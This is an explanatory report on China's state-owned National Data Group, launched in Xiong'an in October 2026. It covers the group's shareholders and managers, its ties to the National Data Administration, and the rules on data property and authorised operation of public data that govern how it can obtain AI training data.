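# China's state-owned National Data Group and its role in AI development

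## What China set up in October 2026, and why

National Data Group Co., Ltd. (国家数据集团, which some English-language reports call China National Data Group) is a wholly state-owned Chinese company. Its main business is to gather records now scattered across many places, turn them into products and services, and supply datasets for training artificial intelligence. China launched it on 20 October 2026 in Xiong'an, a new city in Hebei province, south of Beijing. The company is only weeks old, most accounts of it come from Chinese state media, and most of what they describe is still planned.

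### The launch

On 20 October, the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which acts as owner of China's central state companies, issued a notice that the State Council, China's cabinet, had approved the new National Data Group. SASAC would act as investor on the State Council's behalf and add the company to its list of enterprises. 第一财经's *国务院国资委：组建国家数据集团有限公司* (2026) reported the notice the same evening.

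The ceremony that day carried more political weight. Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group that leads the Communist Party, unveiled the company's plaque before ministry and provincial officials, company managers and heads of research institutes. Ding said the company mattered for seizing the opportunities in AI, building a "Digital China" (the government's long-running programme to digitise the economy and public administration) and giving the country new competitive advantages.

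According to *丁薛祥在河北雄安新区出席国家数据集团有限公司成立大会并调研* by 齐 (2026), a reporter for the state news agency Xinhua, Ding told the company to deepen its data services, build data infrastructure faster and work on core technologies, while balancing development against security. He also told it to improve its corporate governance, stick to its main business and keep the Party's leadership present throughout its formation and growth. China Daily's *New data group to boost digital economy, AI* (2026) translated the overall ambition as a "world-class data technology enterprise".

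According to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier attends inauguration of state-owned enterprise focused on data* (2026), Ding also called on government departments to step up support, local authorities to provide the necessary resources and related companies to cooperate. The group will need all of this because it is a new company with little data of its own, and other bodies hold nearly all the data it hopes to develop.

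Neither Xinhua account of the speech contains a target, a budget or a deadline. The speech's list of tasks is more informative than its praise, which is stock language. Ding also attended the opening of the government's data agency in October 2023. According to asiae.co.kr's *Official Launch of China's National Data Bureau*, he described that agency in almost the same words, as a significant decision that the Party leadership had taken from a strategic perspective.

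### A central enterprise, and the agencies around it

A central state-owned enterprise is a company that China's central government, rather than a province or city, administers directly. Such a company "undertakes special social and economic responsibilities", according to Yicai Global's *China Sets Up First Central SOE for Data Science in Shanghai*, which describes an earlier example. The state expects it to serve policy as well as earn money. SASAC exercises the State Council's ownership rights in these companies, though it shares the equity in National Data Group with state telecom, power and city-development companies.

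State media presented the group as the 100th central enterprise, which refers to the current total rather than the order of founding. According to 金融界's *第100家央企来了，国家数据集团成立！* (2026), SASAC's list fell from 100 to 99 in July 2026, when the oil company Sinopec completed its takeover of China National Aviation Fuel, and the data group brought it back to 100.

On launch day, the state news agency Xinhua wrote that the company filled a gap among state-owned players in the data field (新华社, *新华鲜报｜主业聚焦数据领域，这家新央企揭牌亮相*, 2026). That gap was for a general-purpose data company at national level, since SASAC already had a data company for logistics. That company, China Digital Connection, opened in Shanghai in December 2024 with registered capital of 10 billion yuan, and it pools data from highways, railways, waterways, aviation and ports. The Hong Kong newspaper SCMP described it then as China's "first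 state-owned enterprise specialising in data integration and technology". The new group has three times the capital and is not limited to one sector.

SASAC owns the group, but the rules for data come from the National Data Administration (NDA), a government agency under the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planner. According to Xinhua's *China inaugurates national data administration* (2023), the NDA's duties include coordinating how data resources are shared, developed and applied, and fostering the infrastructure for doing so. At the group's launch, Zhang Xianghong, an expert on a committee that advises the NDA, told reporters that the NDA designs policy and the basic rules for data, while the group handles development and day-to-day market operations. The regulator and operator are formally separate, but the group's general manager, Chen Ronghui, is a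 former deputy head of the NDA.

### Three roles in plain words

Officially, the group is a "national team" for data services, a leader in connecting data infrastructure, and a strategic force for data science and technology, though these descriptions sound grander than its work.

Data services means preparing and providing data for clients. The group has promised "inclusive and secure" services to users and what Chinese policy calls data governance for whole industries. This governance is mostly the laborious work of sorting, correcting, standardizing and documenting records so that people outside the original office can use them. The group ties this work to the government's "AI Plus" initiative, which promotes the use of AI across the economy.

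In its infrastructure role, the group is supposed to lead in connecting the many data systems that governments and companies across China have built separately, so that a user of one can reach data in another. According to China Daily, an official guideline defines data infrastructure broadly, as anything that supports the collection, transmission, processing, circulation, use and security of data.

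The company's technology role is harder to pin down because the launch reports do not name the technologies. Andrew Stokols, who writes a newsletter on Chinese cities, draws on a Xinhua feature to connect the role with the promise to supply the AI industry with high-quality datasets and corpora (large collections of text or other material for training models) in *China's National Data Group 国家数据集团* (2026). The company's registered scope of business covers data processing, AI application software and public data platforms for AI, according to 钛媒体's *国家数据集团有限公司已完成工商登记，注册资本300亿元* (2026). A registered scope shows what a company is allowed to do, and Chinese companies often register for far more than they take up.

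### The official reasons

Officials and the analysts quoted in state media all described much the same problems. Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) summarized them most briefly: large amounts of data are scattered across departments, industries and fields, barriers keep the data from circulating, preparing it is expensive, and there are too few high-quality datasets.

A provincial data company in central China had earlier tried to do the same job, merging records from different government departments, according to *a new SOE*, an undated English summary of reporting by the Chinese newspaper Economic Observer. It struggled because the departments used inconsistent formats and because it was unclear who owned the records. Resolving these problems takes staff time and negotiation rather than computing power, and each data company that starts from scratch has to resolve them again.

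Raw data is plentiful in China, which produced 52.26 zettabytes in 2025, according to a national survey cited by Xinhua. (A zettabyte is about a trillion gigabytes.) That was 27 per cent more than the year before and about 27 per cent of the world total. The survey attributed about 90 per cent of the increase to companies. This is awkward for a state-run supplier, because the data most obviously within the state's reach is public data, which government departments and institutions generate while providing public services. Examples include business registrations and weather readings. Research firm Trivium China's *Can state data make China’s AI industry more competitive?* (2025), published in February 2025, well before the launch, said the state hoped to make public data available to AI companies for training. But if the scarce and valuable records are mostly commercial, opening government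 files will meet only part of the need.

Outside observers agree with much of this diagnosis. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) advises Congress and regards China's data policy as part of a contest with the United States. USCC's *The People’s Republic of Data* (2026), a brief published two months before the launch, argued that AI developers have largely exhausted the open web and that firms and institutions hold the data that remains scarce, such as industrial operating records and machine measurements that never reach the internet. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated a Chinese draft plan from April 2026. The introduction to that translation, CSET's *Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), likewise described data as a growing bottleneck for Chinese AI, particularly for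 robots and other systems that act in the physical world.

Stokols also sees the national company as an effort to consolidate China's many existing local data exchanges and provincial data companies, which some people thought were ineffective at getting public data used.

The problem is much better established than the case for solving it with a central company. Trivium China's *National data management SOE reportedly on the way* (2025), published when the plan was first reported, set out arguments on both sides. A large organisation can afford to convert data from many sources to one format and is powerful enough to enforce standard prices. But state enterprises are not known for inventive data management, bureaucracy could slow the market down, and data may not suit central management as oil does. The last of these doubts seems the most serious. Oil is much the same to every refinery, but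 hospital scans that are useless to a bank may be exactly what a medical AI firm needs, so a central supplier has to find out what each buyer can use.

### From policy to company

The group's origins lie in a change of economic doctrine. Chinese planners speak of "factors of production", meaning the basic inputs to an economy, and they decided that data was one of them. Once data counts as an input like land or capital, the state has to settle who may hold it, what it costs and who brings it to market. The main dates are these:

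- 2019–2020: The Party's Central Committee listed data among the factors of production in 2019. In April 2020 the Central Committee and the State Council ranked it with land, labour, capital and technology, according to USCC. (Some accounts, including Yicai Global's *China Forms Data Resource Development Firm in Xiong’an New Area* (2026), attach the change to a document from the end of 2022. That document set out rights to hold, process and trade data.)
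- 25 October 2023: The NDA opened, seven months after the government announced plans for it.
- 13 February 2025: The business news service Yicai, also known as China Business Network (CBN), reported that SASAC was preparing a national data company. Chinascope's *CBN* gives that date for the report, and Trivium China, writing on Friday 14 February, also placed the first domestic reports on the Thursday.
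- September 2026: The company came into legal existence in Xiong'an, with registered capital of 30 billion yuan. The Chinese press reported the registration details only on 27 October.
- 20 October 2026: SASAC published its notice and Ding unveiled the plaque.

The company's emphasis shifted toward AI in the twenty months between the first report and the launch. The February 2025 reports described it mainly as a remedy for a sluggish data market. It would integrate and operate national data resources in energy, transport, finance, medical care and manufacturing, and AI was one of several tools that might help it run secure transactions. By October 2026, Ding listed AI first among the benefits, and the group was promising datasets to the AI industry. A unified data market was still part of the plan presented at the launch, so the company has two jobs, making that market work and supplying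 AI developers with data. These could conflict, for example if the datasets that developers want most are the ones their holders least want to sell.

The company has nearly the same name as the China National Data Group Alliance, a separate body that 21 data companies formed at a conference in Shanghai on 20 October 2024, two years to the day before the company's launch. *China Sets Up National Data Group to Spur Development of Digital Economy* (Zhou, 2024) is about the alliance, though its title could be read as referring to the company. The alliance is an association of existing firms, including Shanghai Data Group and Jiangsu Data Group, that agreed to share resources and technology across regional borders. The 2026 company is a single enterprise with its own capital and a place on SASAC's list.

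### Why Xiong'an

China decided in April 2017 to build Xiong'an as part of a plan to develop Beijing, the port city of Tianjin and Hebei province together. The new city is meant to take over universities, hospitals, company headquarters and other institutions that do not have to be in Beijing, which planners call "non-capital functions". After the ceremony, Ding visited a satellite company, a university campus, a hospital branch and a science park in Xiong'an, and urged officials to advance the relocation.

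The data group fits the policy in a slightly new way. Song Ding of the China Development Institute, a think tank, pointed out in *China establishes National Data Group in Xiong'an* (Tao and Ma, 2026) that the group never had a headquarters in Beijing to move. SASAC's explanation, as carried by Xinhua (新华社), is almost entirely about the city. SASAC says a headquarters attracts suppliers and customers and gives Xiong'an an industrial base.

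State media also made a technical case for basing the group in Xiong'an. *数汇未来 智启新篇！国家数据集团在雄安揭牌成立* (李 and 李, 2026), a China National Radio report, describes a city whose planners built its digital systems along with its streets. Its computing centre holds more than 40 billion items of data, and the city has over 1.08 million sensors and some 500 kilometres of "digital roads". The group could try out new arrangements for sharing public data in a working city before taking them elsewhere. It has said it wants to make Xiong'an a national model for this.

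The argument has some force, though a count of items doesn't measure how many of them an AI developer could use. A more basic problem is that data is easy to share in Xiong'an because the city's systems are new and its planners designed them together, whereas the group's stated task is to deal with old, incompatible records in provinces and ministries that never planned to share them. A method that works in Xiong'an may not work in places like the central Chinese province whose departments could not agree on a format. Relocation policy explains the choice of city better than data does. The city's state development company, China Xiong'an Group, also holds a tenth of the shares in the venture.

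## Who owns, funds and runs the company

Seven state bodies have committed to provide the group's registered capital of 30 billion yuan, a little over US$4 billion. 钛媒体 published each body's share on 27 October 2026, using data from Tianyancha, an app that republishes company registry records.

| Shareholder | What it does | Stake | Subscribed capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASAC | Owns central enterprises on the State Council's behalf | 20% | 6 billion yuan |
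| China Telecom | Telecom operator | 15% | 4.5 billion yuan |
| China Unicom | Telecom operator | 15% | 4.5 billion yuan |
| China Mobile | Telecom operator | 15% | 4.5 billion yuan |
| State Grid | Power network for most of the country | 12.5% | 3.75 billion yuan |
| China Southern Power Grid | Power network for the far south | 12.5% | 3.75 billion yuan |
| China Xiong'an Group | Development company of the host city | 10% | 3 billion yuan |

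The company's website gives a slightly different list, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *国家数据集团挂牌成立，有何深意？* (2026). It has the State Council where the registry has SASAC, and the Xiong'an New Area Management Committee where the registry has China Xiong'an Group. The two lists probably describe the same arrangement, since SASAC acts for the State Council and the committee governs Xiong'an, whose development company, China Xiong'an Group, holds the shares.

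All the sums in the table are subscribed capital (认缴), which shareholders promise to pay by a date set in the company's articles. A company can register the full amount before receiving any of it. Under China's Company Law, as revised in 2023, shareholders of a limited company normally have up to five years from its founding to pay, in this case until September 2031. The group has an office building, a website and a full set of managers, so someone is funding its operations. But the registry details reported by 钛媒体 include no figure for paid-in capital, and it is unknown how much of the 30 billion yuan the shareholders have paid.

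The promised sum is large for a Chinese data company. By comparison, Zhejiang, one of the richest provinces, registered its own data group in August 2026 with 2 billion yuan in capital, according to 第一财经's *浙江省数据集团登记成立 注册资本20亿* (2026).

### No majority holder, but one owner

No shareholder has a majority. If votes are proportional to stakes, the three telecom operators and China Xiong'an Group could together outvote SASAC and the two power companies by 55 per cent to 45.

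Such a vote is hard to imagine, because all five telecom and power companies are themselves central enterprises owned by SASAC. Counting their shares with its own, SASAC is the ultimate owner of 90 per cent of the group, and a local government is the ultimate owner of the other 10 per cent. No private or foreign investor has a share. Chinese officials call this a 国有全资公司, a company in which several state investors hold all the equity.

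SASAC has promised only a fifth of the capital, while the phone and grid companies have promised 21 billion yuan, or 70 per cent. Wang Chunhui, a professor at Nanjing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told Southern Metropolis Daily that the mix of shareholders combines the central government's authority, Xiong'an's freedom to try out reforms, and the infrastructure and data of two basic industries. In People's Daily's *国家数据集团成立，有何深意？* (2026), Sun Yi of the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences said the shareholders cover most of the physical needs of a national data system, because the phone companies own networks and computing centres and the grid companies supply the electricity.

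Owning shares gives these companies a reason to help the group but does not oblige them to hand over their records. So far their help consists mainly of statements. Yu Yun, who heads digital work at China Southern Power Grid, promised "full support" and said the company would connect its energy data-sharing system to the group's national platform. Xiong'an has gone further by setting up a task force with six working groups to help the group settle in, a local official told People's Daily. The official said the two sides were in contact every week and had begun working together on online government services and digital identity.

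The telecom operators' interests are more mixed. China Telecom, for example, has its own cloud business, Tianyi Cloud, and might prefer to sell a data service itself rather than pass the business to a company in which it owns 15 per cent.

### How control works

SASAC's notice of 20 October gave it the duties of investor, which in China means approving the company's articles of association, assessing its results and collecting the state's share of any profit. SASAC does not necessarily choose the company's leaders. Securities Times' *新央企落地雄安！国家数据集团官网已上线* (2026) quotes the company describing itself as an important "backbone" enterprise managed directly by the central authorities. Officials normally use this phrase for the fifty or so most important central enterprises. The Party's central leadership selects the chairman and general manager of those companies through its Organisation Department,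 which handles senior appointments across the Party and government. SASAC appoints the heads of most other central enterprises.

Xinhua reported that the group ranks 28th in the official directory of central enterprises, a high place for a company with hardly any business yet. The directory's order reflects official standing more than size.

The company's main internal body is the Party group (党组), a committee of senior managers who are Party members. Under the Party's rules for state enterprises, the group discusses major business decisions before they go to the board. All seven people on the company's leadership page belong to the group, and three of them are also directors. The chairman leads both the board and the group, as the group's secretary, and the general manager is a deputy secretary.

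One of the seven, Wang Dayu, leads a discipline inspection team stationed in the company by the Party's anti-corruption body, the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, and its state counterpart, the National Supervisory Commission. The team answers to those two bodies, which gives it some independence from the chairman. *国家数据集团领导班子成员一览* (2026), a set of profiles from the telecom news site C114, lists Wang's duties as internal discipline, political supervision, clean conduct, inspections and risk oversight. Such teams can also investigate managers. On 8 October 2026, Securities Times reported that the equivalent team at China Unicom was investigating the former head of that company's Jiangsu branch for suspected serious violations of discipline and law.

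This system gives the central authorities many ways to make the group follow policy. Minority shareholders and the profit motive have much less influence. Wang Chunhui called the group a "strategic, functional" state enterprise that does not put maximising short-term profit first. That may be sensible for a company whose early work is cleaning up other people's records, but it also means that managers could not conclude from poor sales alone that there was no demand for what they had built.

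### The managers

Jian Qin, the chairman, Party secretary and legal representative, comes from the telecom industry. Jian was born in 1966 and has a doctorate in economics. Jian ran China Mobile's subsidiaries in Jiangxi, Sichuan and Guangdong, became a deputy general manager of the parent company, and moved to China Post in 2023. In March 2024 Jian became general manager of China Unicom, according to the official CVs in 长安街知事's *新央企董事长、总经理亮相* (2026). The work there centred on computing networks, digital infrastructure and internet services for industry. This experience is useful for building a national network of data systems, but less relevant to finding out what data an AI developer would pay for.

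Chen Ronghui, the general manager, has worked in more parts of the data business than anyone else on the team. Born in 1970, Chen has a doctorate from Fudan University and spent much of a long career in the Fujian provincial government, which began digitising its administration early. Chen headed the province's big-data bureau, then became general manager of its state data company, and joined the NDA as a deputy head in December 2023. Chen moved to the group in October 2026, the second time Chen had gone from a data regulator to a state data company.

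Hu Xiao, a deputy general manager, previously led the network data bureau of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. According to C114, Hu has long experience in data security, compliance and personal information protection. The group wants to combine records from many owners, including records about identifiable people, so it will need someone who can judge early on which combinations would be illegal.

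Four of the team's seven members, including Jian, came from the three telecoms operators, which together own 45 per cent of the group. Cheng Jianjun, a director and deputy Party secretary, was a deputy general manager of China Mobile. Chen Haibo, the other deputy general manager, ran China Unicom's Beijing branch. Luo Laifeng, the chief accountant, came from China Telecom and had earlier run its payments subsidiary. None of the seven's published careers includes a job at an AI developer or at either of the two power companies, which together own a quarter of the group. Three of the seven also held senior posts in Fujian: Chen Ronghui in the provincial government, Cheng at the province's telecom regulator and Chen Haibo at the local branch of China Unicom.

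### What the NDA does and what the group does

Formally, the National Data Administration (NDA) writes policy and the National Data Group does business. By early 2025 the NDA had already issued more than twenty policies on how to register, trade and price data, according to *a new SOE*.

Chen Li, who heads a research institute called People's Data, described a wider arrangement in People's Daily Online's *央地协同 数据要素改革进入实体操盘新阶段* (2026). It also includes a national committee that sets technical standards and the World Data Organization, which provides a forum for international discussion. The group would concentrate on infrastructure and basic data and leave processing, compliance checks, brokerage and the development of particular applications to other firms. Chen Li also said that the group has no authority over the provincial data groups. This is an outside expert's description, and no published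 rule yet bars the group from the work that Chen Li assigned to other firms.

In practice the two bodies are closer than a regulator and a company it regulates usually are. They held a working meeting in Beijing on 18 November 2026, four weeks after the launch. According to 第一财经, the group was required at the meeting to treat the country's major data strategies as its own responsibility, concentrate on its main business and expand its work in data development, technology and infrastructure. It was also told to "form capabilities as soon as possible", an official acknowledgement that it did not yet have them.

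With these instructions, the NDA treats the group as its agent. The published summary does not cover the NDA's supervision of the group or equal treatment for the group's competitors. The NDA owns no shares in the group, but it gives it tasks and has an interest in its success, because the group is now the most visible means of carrying out the NDA's policy.

### A former rule-maker in charge

Chen Ronghui's appointment raises the same problem. As a deputy head of the NDA, Chen helped lead the agency that sets rules for trading data, and now runs a company that will trade it.

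In late December 2025, while Chen was still at the NDA, the agency held its annual work conference in Beijing. The NDA's *National Data Work Conference Calls for Accelerated Cultivation of Three Types* (2026) describes the roles the conference set out for data exchanges, companies that run data circulation platforms and firms that provide data services. Ten months after the conference, Chen took charge of a company that plans to run platforms and provide data services, among other work. Nothing suggests that the NDA drew up these roles with the group in mind. But Chen, unlike competitors, would know which rules the agency was still drafting in October.

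Stokols also noticed the overlap and added that Liu Liehong, the NDA's first head, and Jian, the group's chairman, both came from China Unicom. This connection is weaker than it looks because Liu left for the NDA in 2023, before Jian joined China Unicom in 2024.

Supporters see the same facts as an advantage. Wang Chunhui argued that Jian's experience running large companies and Chen's knowledge of data rules complement each other and would help the group combine commercial work with compliance. The argument has some merit because many of the rules are new and the data belongs to cautious government offices, where an official who is unsure whether sharing a file is legal will usually refuse. A general manager who knows why a rule exists may be able to tell that official what it permits. Chen has also had to apply such rules as the head of a provincial company, which is probably better preparation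 than writing them.

This is an argument for having such expertise in the company, but it does not show that the company should hire directly from its regulator or that doing so is harmless. The NDA can influence who gains access to public data and how much they may charge, and its officials now deal with a former colleague at the company. They could favour the group without any corruption, for instance by consulting it first, writing standards around the systems it already uses or excusing delays that they would not accept from a private firm. If the group does come to enforce prices and rules on the rest of the market, as Trivium China thought a central company could, its formal separation from the NDA will mean little.

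The Party routinely transfers officials between ministries and state companies. An even closer parallel is Cheng Jianjun, who ran the industry ministry's radio bureau before joining China Mobile in December 2024. The bureau manages the airwaves that mobile operators depend on. Hu Xiao's appointment raises the same question about the CAC. Because such transfers are common, Chen's move is no sign of special treatment, but they also mean that China has no strong habit of keeping regulators and state companies apart.

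Private firms have some access to the NDA. In late August 2026 Liu met seven companies in AI, computing and data, whose requests included common data standards and shared data infrastructure for robots. MLex's *China data regulator weighs industry proposals on AI, data infrastructure* (2026) reported that the agency would consider their proposals. The meeting was before the group's launch, so it doesn't show how the NDA will act when a private firm and the group want the same thing. Six weeks after the launch there was no public case of favouritism, but there had been little time for one to arise. A better test will come when officials decide who may develop the most valuable public records and whether others can get them on equal terms.

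### The earlier data company in Shanghai

China Digital Connection, a logistics data company that opened in December 2024, is a rough guide to how quickly a new central data enterprise gets started. China Daily's *Shanghai's first data tech State-owned enterprise launched* (2024) translates its full name as China Shulian Logistics Information. Its capital is a third of the group's, and it has the narrower purpose of building one national platform for logistics data to reduce the cost of moving goods.

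Its shareholders were also closer to its intended customers. China Daily's list of strategic investors included China Merchants Group, which has large port and shipping businesses, and China Logistics Group, along with the conglomerate China Poly Group and Shanghai's municipal data company. An investor that ships goods can use a logistics platform itself and tell the managers when it isn't working. The new group's telecom and power shareholders may become customers too, but the AI developers it means to serve have no stake in it.

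The best account of the company's recent progress concerns its work with Tianjin, a northern port city that signed a framework agreement with it in April 2026, sixteen months after the company's launch. According to China National Radio's *国家级物流大数据北方节点落户天津* (2026), by November a joint technical team had finished a survey of the city's transport data, covering 600 categories and more than 800 billion records. The partners had also worked on a road transport management platform that handles permits, supervision and services, and they presented it as their first flagship project together.

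In November the company set up a northern subsidiary with Tianjin Port Group and two other local firms. The subsidiary will work on customs clearance, port shipping, refrigerated freight and online freight services. A planned trial in which the city authorises companies to develop its public transport data had not yet started.

That is respectable progress for one city, but most of it is preparation or software for the city's own transport officials. The report gives no figures for data sold, revenue earned or logistics costs saved. The company took about seven months from the Tianjin agreement to survey one sector's records in one city, where it could deal with a single transport authority.

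National Data Group has started faster. On 20 November 2026, a month after its launch, state television reported in *国家数据集团开展首轮央地合作试点* (2026) that the group had begun its first pilots, with Hebei and the north-western region of Ningxia. The pilots cover several fields, including data development, links between computing centres, AI and security, but the report named no finished product. Judging by the survey in Tianjin, the group will probably spend much of its first year or two finding out what data its partners have.

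## How the group can obtain data

The public record does not show that the group received any data when it was founded. SASAC's notice created the company and named its investor, and the registry entry lists the capital that shareholders have promised. No ministry, province or shareholder has announced a transfer of records. Chinese company law accepts some non-cash assets as capital, so a shareholder could in theory contribute data as part of its subscription, but nobody has reported such a plan.

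The group therefore has to get each batch of records from whoever holds it. It can get a government's permission to develop its data, buy or license records from companies, or work on records that stay inside the holder's systems. It can also collect open web pages, though AI developers have mostly done that themselves. Each route depends on what Chinese rules allow data holders to do with the data.

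### Three rights instead of an owner

The basic framework dates from December 2022, when the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the document usually called the "Data Twenty Articles". As Stokols summarises it, the document split control of data into three separate rights: one to hold data, one to process and use it, and one to operate the products made from it. The NDA gave fuller definitions in July 2026, in its trial guidelines on registering data property:

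- Holding means keeping data that the holder obtained lawfully, or having someone else keep it on the holder's behalf.
- Using means processing, combining or analysing data, either to improve a business or to make new data from it.
- Operating means supplying data to others, free or for money. The holder of this right can sell the data, license it, put it into a company as capital or pledge it as security.

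None of these rights amounts to ownership in the usual sense, which would let the holder keep everyone else out. Data is easy to copy, and several parties usually help to create it. A factory's electricity readings, for instance, come from the factory's activity and the grid company's meter. A law that had to name one owner would have to choose between them before anyone could use the readings. Under the NDA's guidelines, the three rights are independent, and several parties can hold the same right over the same data without excluding one another. If a factory's contract lets a machine maker collect readings from its production line, the factory can still obtain those readings and register all three rights in them.

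The right to operate matters most to the group, since a company that may only hold and use data cannot supply it to AI developers. The simplest way to acquire the right to operate is through a contract with someone who has it. Less directly, the guidelines allow a company with the right to use some data to register all three rights in "derived data" made from it, if the company has substantially changed the data's content, form or structure and made it markedly more valuable. A contract can, however, assign the derived data to someone else. The guidelines set no numerical test for derived data, but thousands of machine readings with expert labels attached would probably qualify, while a table with corrected date formats might not.

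Two of the less prominent rules directly affect the group's plans. Under the first, a contractor that processes data for a client can't register any rights in the original, working or finished files, unless a law or the contract provides otherwise. If the group cleans up a ministry's records for a fee, it therefore normally gets no rights to the data. Under the second, if several parties merge their data and their contract doesn't clearly assign rights, each may register the rights to hold and use the merged data, but needs the consent of all the others to register the right to operate it. If thirty provinces' records were merged under such a contract, any one province could block the sale of the dataset.

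### What a certificate proves

Registration is voluntary. An applicant sends a registration body selected by the NDA evidence of where the data came from and who has rights in it. The body checks that the description is accurate, the source is lawful and the rights are clear. It normally publishes the main details for five working days, deals with any objections and issues a certificate, generally valid for no more than five years. The guidelines allow the body ten working days, or twenty in complicated cases, not counting the public notice and objections.

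MLex's *China's trial data-property registry aims to lower costs for data trading* (2026) describes the guide as an attempt to reduce repeated compliance checks. Exchanges and other intermediaries must accept a certificate and may not repeat the review or charge for it again without good reason. This could help a company buying data from hundreds of holders, because it would not have to investigate every seller's title to the data from scratch.

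However, a certificate does not oblige its holder to sell the data, and it gives only limited protection. China IP Law Update's *China's National Data Administration Issues Draft Guidelines for Data Property Registration* (2026) noted that the April draft proposed no new enforcement right, though certificates might help a company list data on its balance sheet or borrow against it. Under the final guidelines, a certificate serves as evidence in a dispute, but an arbitrator or court may still have to decide the outcome.

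On 21 September, 吴 and 刘 (2026) reported in *56家企业和机构获得我国首批数据产权“身份证”* that the first certificates went to 56 companies and institutions. More than 15 of the 56 covered AI-related data. Shenzhen Airlines registered aircraft maintenance data, which it plans to use to develop fault predictions and repair plans for other airlines and airports. The online retailer JD.com registered a dataset for robots and other machines that act in the physical world. It intends to train its own models on the data and later open them to robot companies and universities, if it can do so lawfully and safely. Neither plan requires a national middleman, because the airline wants to sell what it learns from its records rather than the records themselves, and JD.com wants first use of its dataset.

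### Authorised operation of public data

Party and government bodies cannot register property rights in data they collect in their work. Instead, they let a chosen company develop the data, an arrangement called authorised operation, and that company can register rights in the resulting products. The national trial rules for authorised operation, in force since 2025, cover governments at county level and above and the national ministries that oversee particular sectors. The company prepares and develops the data and must offer its products and technical services to the market fairly.

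Local rules fill in most of the procedure, so details vary by city. In outline it runs as follows.

1. The public body enters the resource in a public data registry, which is separate from the property registry. Under Chongqing's 2025 rules, the units that directly hold or manage the data register it with a public institution that the city's data department designates. Operators use the same registry.

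2. The government adopts a plan. Huainan's plan of June 2026, for a city in Anhui province, starts with health care and finance for customers whom banks serve poorly. City management and low-carbon projects are to follow by the end of 2027.

3. It chooses an operator. National rules require fair competition. Under Nanjing's trial rules of 2024, the city publishes a notice and applicants submit an operating plan, a security pledge and an assessment of their own risks. Experts review the applications, as do the agencies supplying the data, the internet regulator and the police. After the city government agrees, the data bureau publishes the proposed operator's name, the scope and the term for five working days, and then signs an agreement.

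4. The operator works in a controlled environment, a computer system in which officials can supervise the processing. A draft from Changzhi, in Shanxi province, states the usual principle: raw data stays inside the system, "usable but not visible", and officials can trace its movement.

5. The finished product goes through checks before sale. It may be a dataset with identities masked, a model, a report or an interface that answers queries, according to Chongqing's 2024 draft. The operator registers the product, and a data exchange may review its compliance before listing it.

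6. The public body and the operator disclose the terms. The NDA has issued a notice on this duty, and in August 2026 it promised closer supervision of how both sides carry it out.

These steps limit whom the group can approach. Beijing's draft of March 2026 would stop city departments from commissioning third parties to build paid data products outside the official procedure. Changzhi's draft would not let individual departments authorise anyone on their own. Chongqing's draft would have the city government authorise its data as a whole at first, then gradually try dividing the work by field. Under such rules, the group cannot get data just by making a deal with a single department, such as a health bureau. It has to become the city's operator, work with the existing one or buy what that operator sells.

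Becoming the operator would also limit what the group could build. *地方数据国企如何走出“省界”？* (2026), a report in the newspaper Beijing News, explains that an operator may not take part, directly or indirectly, in redeveloping public data products that it has already delivered under its authorisation. The rule is meant to leave room for other firms. If the group prepared a city's medical records as the official operator and delivered them as a dataset, it could not then build a diagnostic product from that dataset. This would partly enforce the division of labour that Chen Li of People's Data proposed, in which the group supplies basic data and others make the applications.

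### How far the public route has opened

Chen Ronghui, then still at the NDA, gave the latest national figures on 25 August 2026. Economic Information Daily's *国家数据局：规范开展公共数据授权运营* (2026) reported that the public data registries held more than 300,000 resources, products and services, covering all 97 major divisions of the economy. All 31 mainland provincial-level regions had begun registration, and 25 had actually started authorised operation. Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang, Fujian and Guangdong had each built a full set of local policies.

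The registry total counts both raw resources and the products operators have made from them, so it is a poor measure of how much data a buyer can get. One entry might be a small table and another a province's business register. The figure of 25 is more useful because it means most provinces now have somebody doing this work. That is good for the supply of data but awkward for the group, because others already hold many of the local positions.

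National ministries may be the group's better source of data. 第一财经 also reported that in August the ministries of education, human resources and social security, natural resources, and transport, together with the China Meteorological Administration, were stepping up preparations for authorised operation. National ministries can supply records that cover the whole country in one format, at least where they collect the data themselves, and a national company is a natural candidate to operate them. None of the five bodies has named the group, and they may have their own plans for the data. Transport ministry officials told the same briefing that road traffic datasets were already supporting an AI system that predicts holiday congestion with accuracy above 80 per cent.

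### What a developer sees in Jiangsu

One of the clearest working examples is in Jiangsu, a rich coastal province north of Shanghai, where the provincial data group built and runs a centre for outside firms to develop products from public data. Beijing News calls the centre the "factory" behind a "shop", the provincial data exchange. Two days after the national group's launch, the newspaper reported that 20 source agencies had connected to the centre, and that about 80 firms had moved in and developed 242 products.

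A firm developing a data product works at a dedicated terminal, where it can look up what the data covers and what each field means, and examine samples with identifying details masked. It can then design the product and build it inside the controlled environment, but it does not get a copy of the agencies' original files to keep. When the product is ready, the exchange handles its registration and listing, reviews its compliance and looks for buyers.

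This arrangement suits some uses better than others. A firm building a credit check for small businesses mostly needs to know which fields exist and whether its formula works on them, and the bank that buys the product may only need an answer about one applicant at a time. A company training a large AI model usually wants many complete examples, and wants to inspect them for errors and duplicates and move them to its own computers. Samples and field descriptions would help it decide whether to ask for more, but it would still need the dataset. It could train the model inside the controlled environment if the environment had enough computing power, or buy a masked dataset that the rules allow to leave the environment.

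The count of 242 covers products that firms built, and it comes without sales or user numbers. Guizhou, a poorer south-western province that started trading data early, had attracted more firms but produced fewer products. By May 2026, 154 firms had joined its development space and made 109 products. The two centres show at least that agencies will connect their records when a provincial government has arranged a supervised place for others to use them.

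### Why agencies hold back

Getting those agencies to connect is often the main difficulty. Under the national rules, an agency that received data from another department or region through government sharing needs the supplier's consent before putting that data into authorised operation. A city data bureau may therefore hold copies of records from dozens of departments for administrative use and still be unable to offer them to an operator. A single refusal can block a product that needs tax, property and social insurance records together.

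The NDA thinks departments' reluctance to release data calls for new rules. MLex's *China to unlock government data to fuel AI, emerging industries* (2026) reported that the agency plans to hold departments more accountable for developing their data. The measures Chen described in August were fairly mild. The NDA would set up regular working arrangements with departments that hold a lot of sought-after data, help them write their own policies, and spell out their goals and tasks. Chen mentioned no penalty for departments that fall short. Officials could face serious trouble if records they release later leak, so a list of tasks may not make them more willing to release data.

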